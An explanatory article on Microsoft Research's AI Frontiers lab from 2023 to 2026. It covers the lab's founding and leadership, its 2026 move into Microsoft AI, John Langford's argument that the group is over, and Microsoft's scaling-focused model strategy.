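# Microsoft's AI Frontiers research group, 2023 to 2026

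## How the group was founded, who was in it and what it set out to do

AI Frontiers was a lab of about 50 people in Microsoft Research from October 2023 until September 2026, when Microsoft moved it to another division, Microsoft AI. John Langford, one of its founders, then left the company and declared the group "over" in his blog post *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). Microsoft Research says the lab's work continues under the new structure, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026).

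### The two organisations and the basic terms

Microsoft Research was founded in 1991 and has labs around the world. It describes its work as fundamental research across a wide range of fields, from computer vision to medicine and economics. Microsoft AI (MAI) is the division led by Mustafa Suleyman, who came to Microsoft from the start-up Inflection. GeekWire reports that MAI's Superintelligence team works almost entirely on building Microsoft's own frontier-level models. The Decoder links the team to Microsoft's wish to rely less on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for its models.

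Both organisations work on language models, neural networks that predict the next token in a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the network computes a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Only the draw is random. Langford points out in *Curbing AI with Flight Recorders, Brainwash Entrapment Tests, and 3rd Party Evaluation* that the same history gives the same probabilities, apart from small rounding effects.

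The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Phi-2, a deliberately small model that Microsoft was offering in January 2024, had 2.7 billion.

Training has two main stages, which the research manager Ahmed Awadallah explained in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024). In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. Formally, training adjusts the parameters to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over that text, which means raising the probability of the tokens that actually followed. In post-training, researchers teach the model particular skills or a particular style. They train it on inputs paired with good outputs, or on one input with two outputs, labeled to show which is better.

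An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as running code or using a website, over many steps.

Scaling means improving models by adding parameters, data and computing power while keeping the method much the same. GPT-4, OpenAI's large model of 2023, was the leading example of its success. On the same panel, Sébastien Bubeck, then a Microsoft vice president, called GPT-4 a proof of concept that a very large network, trained for a long time with a lot of data and computing power, could show early signs of humanlike reasoning. He asked which of those ingredients was necessary and how large the network had to be. If a model could work with less than GPT-4 had used, someone could get the same abilities for much less money. Much of the group's work, and of the later dispute about it, concerned that question.

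### The founding

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Langford writes that it became clear to him in 2023 that research had to be more organised than was typical at Microsoft Research. Other groups were putting so much support and focus into language models that one person with a clever idea was likely to arrive "late and unconvincing".

A lone researcher's work would be late because one person cannot build and test as fast as a team. It would be unconvincing because it would lack strong baselines, the existing methods against which a researcher compares a new one. If a researcher shows that a new training method beats ordinary training on a small, hastily assembled model, a sceptic can reply that a little careful tuning would have produced the same gain, and the researcher has no answer. A strong baseline requires a well-built data pipeline, a well-tuned model and a good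 deal of computing time. Langford thought one person could not assemble all that, so even a correct idea would fail to persuade anyone to adopt it.

Langford was recalling events from three years earlier and had just left in disagreement. But the account agrees with what Ece Kamar, the head of the lab, told the January 2024 panel, before any such disagreement. She described a "mission-focused AI lab" that needed coordination, speed and agility, and contrasted it with the usual practice of pursuing independent research directions and making progress on each. So the idea of an organised lab was there from the beginning and was not only Langford's.

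Langford writes that "several other folks thought similarly" and that they organised together to create the lab. Some press coverage of his departure calls him the founder of AI Frontiers, including the headline of Rana Amin's (2026) article in the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, *ضربة لأبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مؤسس AI Frontiers يغادر مايكروسوفت*. Kamar ran the lab. Rafah Hosn, who managed its programmes, spoke on Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* of working "under Ece Kamar's leadership".

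Microsoft Research used the name "AI Frontiers" for a podcast series shortly before the group existed, so early mentions of the name do not always refer to the group. Kamar appeared in the third episode as deputy director of the Redmond lab.

### The founding leadership

A complete list of the founding leadership does not seem to be public, but three names are clear from scattered biographies and titles. Kamar was managing director by January 2024 and later became vice president and lab director. Langford counts himself among the founding leadership. Awadallah appeared on the January panel as a research manager of AI Frontiers. When the host mentioned her new leadership role, Kamar replied that Awadallah and Bubeck had also taken on new roles.

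Bubeck was plainly close to the lab, but it is less clear whether he was ever formally in it. Kamar's remark puts him in the new leadership, although his title that day was vice president of Microsoft GenAI, a different part of the company. He oversaw Microsoft's work on small language models until October 2024, when he left for OpenAI, as Bass (2024) reported in *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI*.

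Microsoft describes Saleema Amershi as a "founding member of AI Frontiers" in her biography, and given her seniority, she was probably also part of its leadership. According to Microsoft Research's description of her job, Hosn worked alongside the leadership team to create the organisation.

Langford writes that every other member of the founding leadership seems to have come to a conclusion similar to his own. Readers can't check this without knowing who the other members were.

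### Where the members came from

The lab drew on at least two older groups. One, in Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters, studied how people and AI systems work together. Microsoft Research's *Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group* lists Kamar and Amershi as members. Amershi had led a team on human-AI interaction and written widely used guidelines for it. Microsoft's *The Human-AI eXperiences (HAX) Team* lists Adam Fourney, Victor Dibia, Gagan Bansal and Hussein Mozannar among her colleagues. At AI Frontiers she led the Magentic (short for "multi-agentic") team, which built much of the lab's agent software.

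Langford and Dipendra Misra both came from the New York lab. At the January 2024 forum, Misra gave a talk on making language models more accurate by simplifying selected layers. Langford said most of the group worked on getting agents to function, while several people in New York wanted "new fundamental capabilities", which meant changing how models learn or are built.

Microsoft Research calls the lab "non-geographical" in its biography of Kamar and advertised the lab's internships in both Redmond and New York, so where people worked should not be given too much weight. But the two kinds of work had different needs. Agent software can run on someone else's model, and developers can try it the day it is released. A new training method can be shown to work only by training a model with it, preferably a large one, which takes computing power and time.

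### Kamar and Langford

Kamar's own research is about AI systems that work reliably in the open world, in collaboration with people. By January 2024 she had been at Microsoft for 13 years, had spent a decade studying the effects of AI on society and had helped to build the company's programme for responsible AI. She advised its internal committee on AI, engineering and ethics. She and her colleagues had been able to experiment with GPT-4 before its release. She told the panel that she wanted AI to be a long-term collaborator with a memory and an understanding of its user's goals, and that she thought the technology was "quite far" from that.

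Langford comes from the mathematical side of machine learning. In 2019 he was a partner researcher in the machine-learning group in New York, specialising in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. He is closely associated with Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source program for fast learning from streams of data. In the months before he left, he was still preparing a release, with coding agents doing much of the work on about 150 outstanding issues.

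His best-known research is on contextual bandits. He, Robert Schapire and their co-authors received the 2023 Seoul Test of Time Award, which honours older papers that have lasted, for a paper on recommending news articles, according to Microsoft Research's *News & features*. In a contextual bandit problem, the system is given a context x (such as information about a reader), chooses one action a from a fixed set (an article to show) and receives a reward r (1 for a click, 0 for none). It gets no information about what the other articles would have earned. Always showing the article that has done best so far may mean never discovering a better one, but experimenting all the time wastes readers' attention. Researchers measure a method by its regret, which is the reward that the best fixed rule for choosing articles would have collected minus the reward the method collected.

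In January 2024 Kamar complained that even the best models were static, interacting with millions of people every day without improving as a result. She wanted a feedback loop in every part of the lab's work. Langford had built much of his career on a related problem, how to learn from the consequences of one's own choices.

In *Headroom for AI development*, Langford, with help from Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb, argued that much better learners than today's models must be possible, since nature has already produced some. His main example was a child learning to talk. A person reading 300 words a minute (the post has "per second", but the arithmetic only works per minute) takes in about 6.5 tokens a second. Speech is about half as fast, and a child spends much of the day asleep or doing other things, so one token a second is a fair average. At that rate, a child would need 31 years to hear a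 billion tokens. A recent Phi model had trained on 10 trillion, ten thousand times as many.

Langford doubts that better training text would close the gap, because the Phi series was already an attempt at that and the gap remained. He also argues that evolution can't have done most of the learning for us. He estimates that the genetic changes since the split from chimpanzees that could encode language come to about 3.5 million bits, which is too little to hold a trained language model and about five orders of magnitude fewer than the number of parameters in a modern one.

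There might be room for a much better learning rule, however, which is what a research lab would be looking for. One weakness of the comparison is that a child does not learn from words alone. It also sees, touches and gets answers, and Langford concedes that more interactive ways of collecting data could help and that hardly anyone had explored them. The argument is a good reason to think improvement is possible, but it gives no idea how long the search would take or whether 50 people could do it.

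### What the lab said it was for

In January 2024, Kamar gave the group's mission as "expanding the frontiers of AI capabilities" and described its research as a pyramid. Base models such as Phi formed the bottom. Above them came specialisation, in which researchers train a base model further for a subject or skill; her example was Orca, another family of small models. At the top was orchestration, in which software such as AutoGen splits a task among several agents when no single prompt can solve it reliably. She also wanted better evaluation at every level, both of the models and of the whole systems built from them. She considered existing tests inadequate, and compared evaluation to the headlights that a fast-moving lab needs to see where it is going.

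The wording of the mission varied after that. Kamar's biography lists "capabilities, efficiency and control". In Microsoft Research's *Career opportunities*, the aim is to "expand the pareto frontier of AI capabilities, efficiency, and safety". A Pareto frontier is the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Expanding it means, for example, finding a model that is cheaper to run than any equally capable one and no less safe.

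The lab probably did not replace control with safety as a goal in any meaningful way. The biography and the job notices are undated, and Awadallah's biography on Microsoft's site includes both in the phrase "capability, efficiency, control, and safety".

In an earlier version of its page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, the lab listed its research areas as foundation models, platforms for learning agents, and evaluation, and promised continuous work on "current architectures and learning signals". That fairly describes the work of Langford and his New York colleagues. The version that Microsoft Research (2024) first posted in January 2024 and last revised on 10 July 2026 has a different mission. It says the promise of generative AI will be fulfilled only when people look at the world "through an agent-native lens", picturing agents and humans working side by side without the constraints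 of existing procedures.

Three areas follow from this. Adaptive agents are long-running agents that learn and adjust across tasks. Agentic robustness means making agents reliable in real conditions. In agentic ecosystems, many autonomous agents work with people, and research in this area includes rethinking how the work itself is done.

The page no longer lists architecture and training methods as a separate area, though the portfolio includes "model optimization techniques" and the list of past work includes Memento and Dion, a method for training models. An agent that learns over long periods may also need a new kind of model underneath. Still, the fundamental work that Langford cared about most already had a smaller place in the lab's stated plans two months before the move into Microsoft AI, when the lab's public mission was about agents.

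### How the work was organised

Langford places AI Frontiers "somewhere in the messy middle" between top-down research, where managers choose the projects, and bottom-up research, where researchers do. He admits that resolving disagreements was sometimes quite hard. Microsoft Research described the arrangement as freedom to pursue ideas together with "focused, collaborative execution".

The lab worked to short deadlines. Hosn said researchers now thought three months ahead instead of six years, because in three months a hundred others would have worked on the same question. She recalled that a team could once pilot an invention for three months and then take a year to turn it into a product. Now her colleagues looked for product teams whose scientists had similar questions and worked with them from the start, for months. Bubeck thought it meaningless to plan ten years ahead in AI. Awadallah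 said some findings reached use within weeks or months. The host, Ashley Llorens, expected the lab to provide a more coherent channel from research into products.

One of Langford's reasons for leaving was that his research had no path to real use. The hope of putting research to use was always going to be easier to meet for some projects than for others. Three months is long enough to build and release an agent framework, but rather short for inventing a new way to train language models, testing it at several sizes and persuading another team to risk an expensive training run on it. Kamar seems to have seen this difficulty, since she said the lab benefited from being inside Microsoft Research because other groups there could pursue riskier, longer projects that a fast-moving lab might not be able to take on.

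Langford calls computing power "an often-severe bottleneck" for the lab but gives no figures, so the shortage can't be compared with what rival labs faced. It presumably hurt the work on training methods most, because a convincing comparison needs a strong baseline, and producing one takes computing time. The same problem had led to the lab's founding.

To avoid duplicated effort, the lab used a monorepo, a single code repository that holds many projects. AI Frontiers gave everyone at Microsoft Research access to it by default. Among other things, it contained a complete, working set of code for pretraining "edge scale" models, which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Langford discussed this code in *Research at AI Speed*, his keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026.

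Such code is duller than a new algorithm and takes far more work than outsiders tend to expect. Someone has to prepare the data, spread the training over many processors, recover from crashes and test the result, and an unnoticed mistake at any step can spoil a comparison. A shared version gave a single researcher a respectable baseline to start from, which the lone researcher of 2023 had lacked. Langford knew of at least four attempts at Microsoft to build such a pipeline, and the other three were not in repositories open to Microsoft Research. The lab had perhaps solved the problem for its neighbours, but teams across the company were still duplicating the work.

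Langford's overall impression was that the organisation was succeeding, given its size and compared with what its members had managed before. He helped to found the lab, so he is not a neutral judge, but he claims only that its members did better through organised research than they had separately. He does not claim that 50 people could match the output of a much larger laboratory.

### Timeline

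| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Microsoft Research founds AI Frontiers | Microsoft Research |
| 30 January 2024 | Kamar presents the lab at the Microsoft Research Forum | Microsoft Research |
| 14 October 2024 | News of Bubeck's move to OpenAI | Bass |
| 10 July 2026 | Last revision of the lab's page with the "agent-native" mission | Microsoft Research |
| Early September 2026 | Microsoft moves the lab into Microsoft AI | Langford |
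| October 2026 | Langford gives his keynote at COLM | Langford |
| 6 November 2026 | Langford announces his departure and writes that the group "is over" | Langford |

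## Langford's case that the group is over

Langford published *The End of AI Frontiers* on 6 November 2026, about two months after Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI. In this farewell post of about a thousand words, he argues informally that the small lab was doing pioneering work when Microsoft moved it, without its members' consent, into a division whose leaders believe in scaling and do not want research. Once there, he writes, he could not get new methods used or even seriously considered, and he saw little chance of doing better from Microsoft Research. If he is right, what the founders set up in 2023 is gone, even if many of the staff remain.

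### What happened after the move

Nobody disputes that the move took place, but the lack of consent is harder to assess. Langford writes that "we" were "non-consensually reorged away", and he knows whether anyone asked him. But he doesn't say whether Kamar, who ran the lab, agreed to the move or argued against it. Companies often reorganise people without asking them, so the complaint is persuasive only if researchers at Microsoft Research had reason to expect better, as Langford thinks they did.

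The refusals matter more to his case. He was in Microsoft AI for nine weeks at most, since the move came in early September and he had left by the time of the post. His failure to get a method into use in that time doesn't show much, because a team preparing a large training run settles its methods well ahead, and it would be odd to change them for newcomers. The lack of serious consideration is stronger evidence, because considering an idea takes only a few meetings and perhaps a small test.

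Langford names three inventions from the New York side of the lab: a training objective called next-latent prediction, the Dion3 optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters), and the full-bandwidth transformer, a variant of the standard architecture for language models. Presumably he proposed at least some of these, but he doesn't say to whom, or what answer he got. If managers told him to come back with results from a bigger model, that was a reasonable demand, and it reflected much the same problem of weak evidence that had led him to help found the lab. If they said they were not interested in new methods, his case is much stronger.

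### What he concluded about the new leaders

Langford describes the philosophy of the leaders who came from Inflection as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He was in a much better position than any outsider to judge what they believed, but he inferred it over a few weeks and in unhappy circumstances.

Langford's case also depends on what counts as research. He writes that in a scaling-only organisation, most of the effort goes into getting, making and refining data, which was "quite a step away" from his group's work. Many people would call that research too, and AI Frontiers had done a lot of it, since the Orca models came from work on making better training data. So the mismatch he describes applies more to him and his New York colleagues than to the lab as a whole. His claim is most plausible if "not research" means that Microsoft AI's leaders keep the architecture and the training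 objective more or less fixed and look for improvement elsewhere.

He also writes that there was "plenty of evidence" that the new leaders did not really want the group, but he gives none, perhaps to protect colleagues who still work there. If Microsoft AI's leaders did not want the lab, it is a bit puzzling that it ended up with them. Langford doesn't say who ordered the move or why. Someone more senior may have made the decision, or Microsoft AI's leaders may have wanted the people who built agents but not those who worked on training methods.

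### What he concedes about scaling

Langford grants that the merger could make sense on the surface. Combining two AI organisations lets a company concentrate its effort, and each was ahead of the other in some areas, though Microsoft AI was much larger. He also grants that there is plenty of evidence that bigger models predict better, and that returns to scale are "far more predictable" than returns to research.

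A manager who has to justify billions of dollars of spending will naturally prefer building a larger model to trying a new idea, because the larger model's results are easier to predict. When engineers plot a model's prediction error against its size and the amount of training data, the points tend to fall on a smooth curve. They can train a few small models and extend the curve to estimate how well a model ten times as large will predict before anyone pays for it. They can't draw such a curve for an idea that nobody has tried.

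Langford's objection is to doing nothing else. He calls a scaling-only policy "misdirected and not fun", and also an understandable mistake: people get tired of balancing innovation against size, so they adopt one completely and drop the other. (That it is not fun is a good reason for a researcher to leave, but not much of a criticism of the company.)

He invites readers to "do the math" on what they would lose, without doing it himself. A simple version goes like this. Suppose a company is going to spend B dollars on training and running models. Researchers have a probability p of finding a method that gives the same capability for a fraction s less money, and the search costs C. The search is worth paying for if

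p × s × B > C

As an illustration, with a budget of $10 billion, a saving of 10% and a one-in-twenty chance of success, the left side is $50 million, enough to pay 50 researchers a million dollars each. Because the left side grows with the budget, B, the same research is worth more to a company that spends more on scaling. By this reasoning, people who believe in scaling should be especially keen on efficiency research. Langford's own example involves a much larger saving. He thinks experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, suggest that a new architecture might halve the costs of training and running a model.

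There are decent replies to this. Nobody knows p, and a sceptic would put it well below one in twenty, since many methods that help small models stop helping at larger sizes. C includes the computing time for tests and any delay to the main model, as well as salaries. A company can also let others do the searching. ByteDance made its experiments public, so Microsoft can read about them for free.

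Free-riding is probably the best of these replies, but it only works if somebody at the company can recognise a good idea in a paper, rebuild it and test it properly, which takes people rather like Langford's group. If he is right that he could not get new methods seriously considered, Microsoft AI was not doing even this cheap form of research, at least not with him.

### How long he has held this view

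Langford held these views before the bad autumn. In *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, which he wrote while GPT-4 was still new, he credited the model's success to method as well as scale. He attributed it to the combination of next-word prediction over a vast amount of text, a large and deep transformer, and a small amount of reinforcement learning at the end. Citing an OpenAI paper, he estimated that the reinforcement learning had improved the quality of the responses by two to three orders of magnitude, using a tiny amount of data compared with next-word prediction. He also guessed that OpenAI had chosen next-word prediction because it was simple and therefore easy to scale, and that there might be a better objective.

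However, he admitted in the same post that GPT-4 had surprised him, and that until then he had thought of language models as "really good autocomplete". This is some evidence against his case, because he should allow that scaling could surprise him again.

In his later post *Headroom for AI development*, Langford argues from history against settling on one architecture. Speech recognition researchers spent decades on hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, before deep learning overtook those models. Deep learning also displaced support vector machines, and transformers then displaced convolutional networks, which had been the usual choice for images. Langford thought the same might happen to today's language models. This history is a good reason not to assume that the current design is final. It is less useful to a manager deciding whether to fund a particular group, because many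 more methods failed than displaced their predecessors.

Langford also used examples from animals. The Portia spider has a brain about a million times smaller than a human's, yet it can plan a route to its prey and follow it for up to an hour. Langford estimated that about 100 million numbers could represent the connections in its brain, and asked whether anyone could design a model of that size that could get around in the real world. He was not sure that a model of any size could. A squirrel can find its nuts again after months. To do the same, a transformer would have to keep billions of visual tokens in its context (the input it can draw on at one time). These comparisons suggest that size is not the only thing that matters, but they don't show what kind of model to build.

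In that post he again conceded a point, accepting that the business argument for wasteful learners "may indeed be valid in some cases". The argument is that such a learner may be good enough if a company can collect more data whenever it needs to. He thought this fails where data is scarce or hard to get, as with demonstrations for robots, models that adapt to one person, or translation systems given a new language.

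Developers often work around a model's poor memory and planning by writing an outer program that calls the model as a subroutine and adds tools for whatever it lacks. Langford saw this as a tacit admission that current architectures are limited, and he expected systems trained as a whole to do better eventually. But AutoGen is roughly this kind of outer program, and most of the lab worked on agents. His case against a scaling-only policy therefore mainly supports the research done in New York. Colleagues who built agent software might see the move quite differently, since larger models from Microsoft AI could make their software work better.

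Other researchers share Langford's dislike of scaling but not his confidence that it will end. Four months before Langford's post, Artzi (2026), in *updates 20260713*, complained that scale "keeps marching on" and that the newest models need more and more memory to run. He worried that people would no longer be able to run models on their own machines, which was one motive for his group's work on compression. He had thought "blind scaling" was a phase but admitted that he had been wrong so far. Researchers have been wrong before in expecting scaling to run out soon, though that doesn't make relying on scaling alone the right policy.

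### Why he did not go back to Microsoft Research

After the move, Langford talked to people at Microsoft Research about returning. He doesn't say whether he had an offer, but the obstacles he describes are his own objections to going back.

One of Langford's reasons was that his research would have no path to real use. He reasoned that if he could not interest Microsoft AI from the inside, he was even less likely to do so from a separate organisation. This forecast is sensible, at least for training methods. A new optimizer or architecture is useful only to people who train models, and at Microsoft those who train the largest ones are mostly in Microsoft AI. He could still have published his methods and hoped that other companies would adopt them, as researchers often do, but he wanted the place where he worked to be able to use them.

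He also feared that the "basic deal" at Microsoft Research, that if people do good work, good things happen, had broken down. As far as he could tell, the lab had done good work and Microsoft had moved it away anyway. He would not be surprised if the same thing happened to others until the leaders of Microsoft Research found the will to organise effectively. So he blames managers at Microsoft AI for not wanting the research and managers at Microsoft Research for letting it go.

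This is a lot to conclude from one reorganisation. One could also see the move as a reward. The lab had been badly short of computing power, and Microsoft was putting it into the division that trains the company's own large models. On paper, that was what the New York researchers needed. Langford would presumably answer that more computers don't help if nobody wants the experiments, but he doesn't say whether the lab's access to computing improved after the move.

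### What he means by "over"

EconoTimes noted that Langford does not say whether he means the group he helped organise or the broader lab, which Microsoft says will continue. The rest of his post suggests he means the group. He sends his best wishes to "the folks I leave behind" and says there will be no internships with the people there in the coming year, so he knows some staff remain. He appears to mean that the lab as its founders conceived it has ended, which could be true even if Microsoft kept the name, the projects and most of the employees.

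Langford can imagine a future Microsoft that attracts researchers again, if the people in control "develop a little bit more wisdom".

### His own stake in the dispute

Langford helped to found the lab, and the research that Microsoft AI declined to take up was his own. As EconoTimes noted, he is also a co-author of the paper on the full-bandwidth transformer, so his main example of why research is worthwhile is an idea he helped to develop. ByteDance ran the experiments he cites for it, which makes that evidence somewhat more independent of him. He also has an obvious interest in concluding that the methods were good and the managers were at fault.

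On the other hand, Langford had less need of an excuse than most people who leave a job. He was a founding member of Microsoft Research's New York lab and, in 2021, president of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. He had known Microsoft Research long enough to notice any change in how it treated researchers. And someone motivated only by a grudge would probably not have conceded that his opponents had the more predictable strategy.

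### Public reactions

No colleague or leader of Microsoft AI seems to have publicly confirmed or disputed Langford's account in the weeks after it appeared, so his word is the only evidence for the refusals so far. EconoTimes covered the story on 15 November, citing Microsoft's existing web page but no spokesperson. The first comment under the post was about an expired web address elsewhere on Langford's site. He later added a link to a thread on X, where people may have said more.

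The press coverage adds little evidence because it draws on Langford's post, and some of it goes further than he did. In *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale replacing research*, O’Shei (2026) wrote that Microsoft had "dissolved" the group, whereas Langford complains that Microsoft moved it somewhere it could not do its work. O’Shei, who teaches mobile app development in Paris, thought the preference for scaling commercially understandable, because experiments with algorithms have unpredictable results, which product organisations rarely want. His claim that neglecting efficient architectures "guarantees" rising running costs is too strong. Langford says only that one new architecture might match a model of twice the size, and a company that skips the research can still adopt the result later.

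In Germany, Dobler (2026) attributed the news of the lab's end to Langford in *Microsofts KI-Labor AI Frontiers endet laut Mitgründer Langford* and asked what the restructuring meant for companies that build with AutoGen. Langford mentions AutoGen only as an example of the lab's work on agents and does not say what will happen to it.

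## Microsoft's case for the move into Microsoft AI

Microsoft has given hardly any public explanation for moving AI Frontiers. Its one known statement is on the lab's web page. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft updated the page on 14 September 2026, within two weeks of the move, to say that the lab had joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models there. The updated page gives Kamar's title as corporate vice president and lab director, and lists projects including AutoGen and Fara, a model that operates a computer. In July, Microsoft Research still described AI Frontiers as a lab "within Microsoft Research".

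So Microsoft planned to keep the lab running under the same head and have it work on models as well as agents. The update can't show whether that happened, because Microsoft wrote it days after the move and Langford's complaints are about the weeks that followed.

No executive seems to have defended the decision in public, so the case for it has to come from what Microsoft's leaders have said about Microsoft AI in general and from arguments others have made on the company's behalf. The case is fairly good, but it is stronger for moving the researchers who built agents than for moving Langford and his colleagues in New York.

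### How Microsoft AI came about

In March 2024, when AI Frontiers was five months old, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had built a chatbot called Pi on its own language models. They became the core of a new division, Microsoft AI, which at first mainly ran consumer products such as Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

Microsoft got its most capable models from OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025), it had also agreed as part of that partnership not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that perform at a human level. The two companies then renegotiated, and on 6 November 2025 Microsoft announced a Superintelligence team led by Suleyman, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025)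 treated this as an attempt to catch up in an expensive and crowded race.

Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence and also work closely with" OpenAI, but that getting fully onto that path would take several years. He also spoke to the *Financial Times* of "true self-sufficiency", a remark repeated in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties*. Self-sufficiency is attractive because Microsoft sells AI to businesses, and OpenAI was both its main supplier and a competitor for the same customers.

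The team's official goal is "humanist superintelligence", by which Microsoft AI means very capable systems that serve people and organisations without replacing them. In March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot under another executive, Jacob Andreou, so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman gave staff more ordinary, day-to-day goals for the models. Nadella wanted them to improve products, reduce the cost of serving customers, meet the needs of businesses and achieve "the next set of research breakthroughs". Suleyman promised world-class models over the next five years, with versions tuned for particular business uses. He also wanted to lower serving costs, because Microsoft expected to run AI on an immense scale.

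Less than six months before the lab's move, Nadella stated a principle in his memo that might justify it: "Our org boundaries will simply reflect system architecture and product shape". Under this principle, people who train models would belong together. It is less clear where people who build agent software would belong, since Nadella gave the Copilot platform to different executives.

### What it has built

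Microsoft AI announced seven models in a keynote on 2 June 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). By late August it also had a cybersecurity model, which Ali Farhadi, the head of the Superintelligence team, discussed in an interview (GeekWire, *Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). On 17 November it added two coding models, which Dotson described as a choice between performance and cost (*Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, 2026).

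| Model | Public by | Purpose | Result or availability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Reasoning and software engineering | 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest; 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks | Microsoft AI |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | June 2026 | Cheap coding help | 51% on SWE-Bench Pro | Microsoft AI |
| MAI-Image-2.5 and a Flash version | June 2026 | Making and editing images | Second place on a public image-editing leaderboard | Microsoft AI |
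| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | June 2026 | Turning speech into text | Best average accuracy across 43 languages | Microsoft AI |
| MAI-Voice-2 and a Flash version | June 2026 | Generating speech | 15 languages | Microsoft AI |
| MAI-Cyber-Flash | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | Part of the team's range | GeekWire |
| MAI-Code-2 and a Flash version | November 2026 | Demanding and everyday coding, respectively | Generally available on GitHub | Dotson |

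MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters, about 35 billion, to process each token. Microsoft AI put it in the "medium-sized weight class" and placed its programming score alongside that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

Microsoft AI also works on getting more out of small models, which had been one of AI Frontiers' specialities. MAI-Code-1-Flash has five billion parameters, a seventh of the number that MAI-Thinking-1 uses on each token, and its programming score is only two points lower. Microsoft AI had tuned the smaller model specially for coding, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

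Microsoft AI also adapts its models to particular customers. It is developing a health model with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, and has tuned a model for the consultancy McKinsey. It reported that a model tuned for Excel was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at that work and up to ten times as efficient. The tenfold figure is a projection of output per dollar based on the two companies' prices, so it partly reflects what OpenAI charges.

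Microsoft's self-sufficiency also has limits. When it released its coding models in November, it released Decision-1.1 on the same day, a model built on Google's Gemma 4 that makes quick choices such as where to route a request.

### What a scaling law predicts

The June keynote is the clearest statement of Microsoft AI's belief in scaling. The speaker, probably Suleyman, said, "Intelligence is now a function of compute," and "The scaling laws are holding." The speaker also said that the computing power behind leading models had grown a trillion-fold in 15 years, and expected it to grow another thousand-fold in the next few.

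A scaling law is a formula for the curve that engineers extend from small training runs to large ones. One common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

C is the computing power used in training. L is the model's average prediction error, the same −log p that pretraining lowers. L₀ is the error that would remain however much computing power a company used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Engineers estimate L₀, a and b from the small runs.

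If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power would remove about 11% of the error above L₀. The thousand-fold increase in the keynote would remove about 29%, and removing half would take a million-fold increase. The returns are predictable but shrink quickly. The speaker also called "log linear" improvement the norm, which presumably means that a score rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power.

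The formula predicts a model's errors on text, but does not directly predict whether the model can fix a program or whether anyone will pay for it. If researchers change the architecture, the data or the optimizer, they have to estimate a and b again, and may get better values.

Computing power grew enormously in those 15 years, but researchers also replaced their methods, including by moving to transformers, and this change weakens the keynote's historical argument. A company that had decided in 2011 that intelligence was a function of compute, and had kept its 2011 architecture, would now have a very large model that performed rather poorly.

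Still, predictability matters a lot to Microsoft because it has to order chips and build data centres years before it trains a model on them. Suleyman told staff in March that the long-term computing plan was already "locked".

A new method could also ruin a large training run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run costs $500 million and a new optimizer has a 60% chance of saving a tenth of that and a 10% chance of ruining the run. The expected saving is $30 million and the expected loss is $50 million, so a sensible manager would reject the optimizer even though it would probably work. If tests on medium-sized models reduced the chance of ruin to 2%, the expected loss would fall to $10 million and the optimizer would be worth $20 million, before the cost of the tests. By this reasoning, Microsoft AI would have been right to keep an unproven method out of its main model, but the risk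 would not have justified refusing to test one.

Microsoft has argued that scaling is predictable. Outsiders such as O’Shei, not Microsoft, have argued that the company should therefore avoid risky experiments. O’Shei adds that a company relying only on scale will be vulnerable once extra computing power starts to bring smaller gains.

### The case for putting everyone together

Nadella justified the concentration by saying that the Superintelligence team would have "the talent and compute" to build models that matter to the company. In the keynote, Microsoft AI also argued for "owning the full stack", meaning that one company designs the chips, models and products together. It was adapting MAI-Thinking-1 to Microsoft's own Maia 200 chip and reported a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt when its models ran on that chip. Gains like this favour a single shared model design, since engineers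 would have to redo some of the adaptation work for each new one. A company therefore has a legitimate reason to be slow to change its architecture, even if the new one looks better in theory.

Neither argument was about AI Frontiers. In the lab's case, the best evidence for concentration is Langford's own count of at least four separate attempts at Microsoft to build a training pipeline. Combining some of those teams should free people for more interesting work and might ease the lab's shortage of computing power.

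The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, had faced a more severe shortage of that kind. Its chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that the cost of "extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that such work was very hard to do inside a non-profit. Ai2 had this difficulty even though it was part of a five-year, $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Its experience suggests that small research groups can't compete at the largest scale. But AI Frontiers already belonged to a company with billions to spend, and Microsoft could have given it more computing power without moving it.

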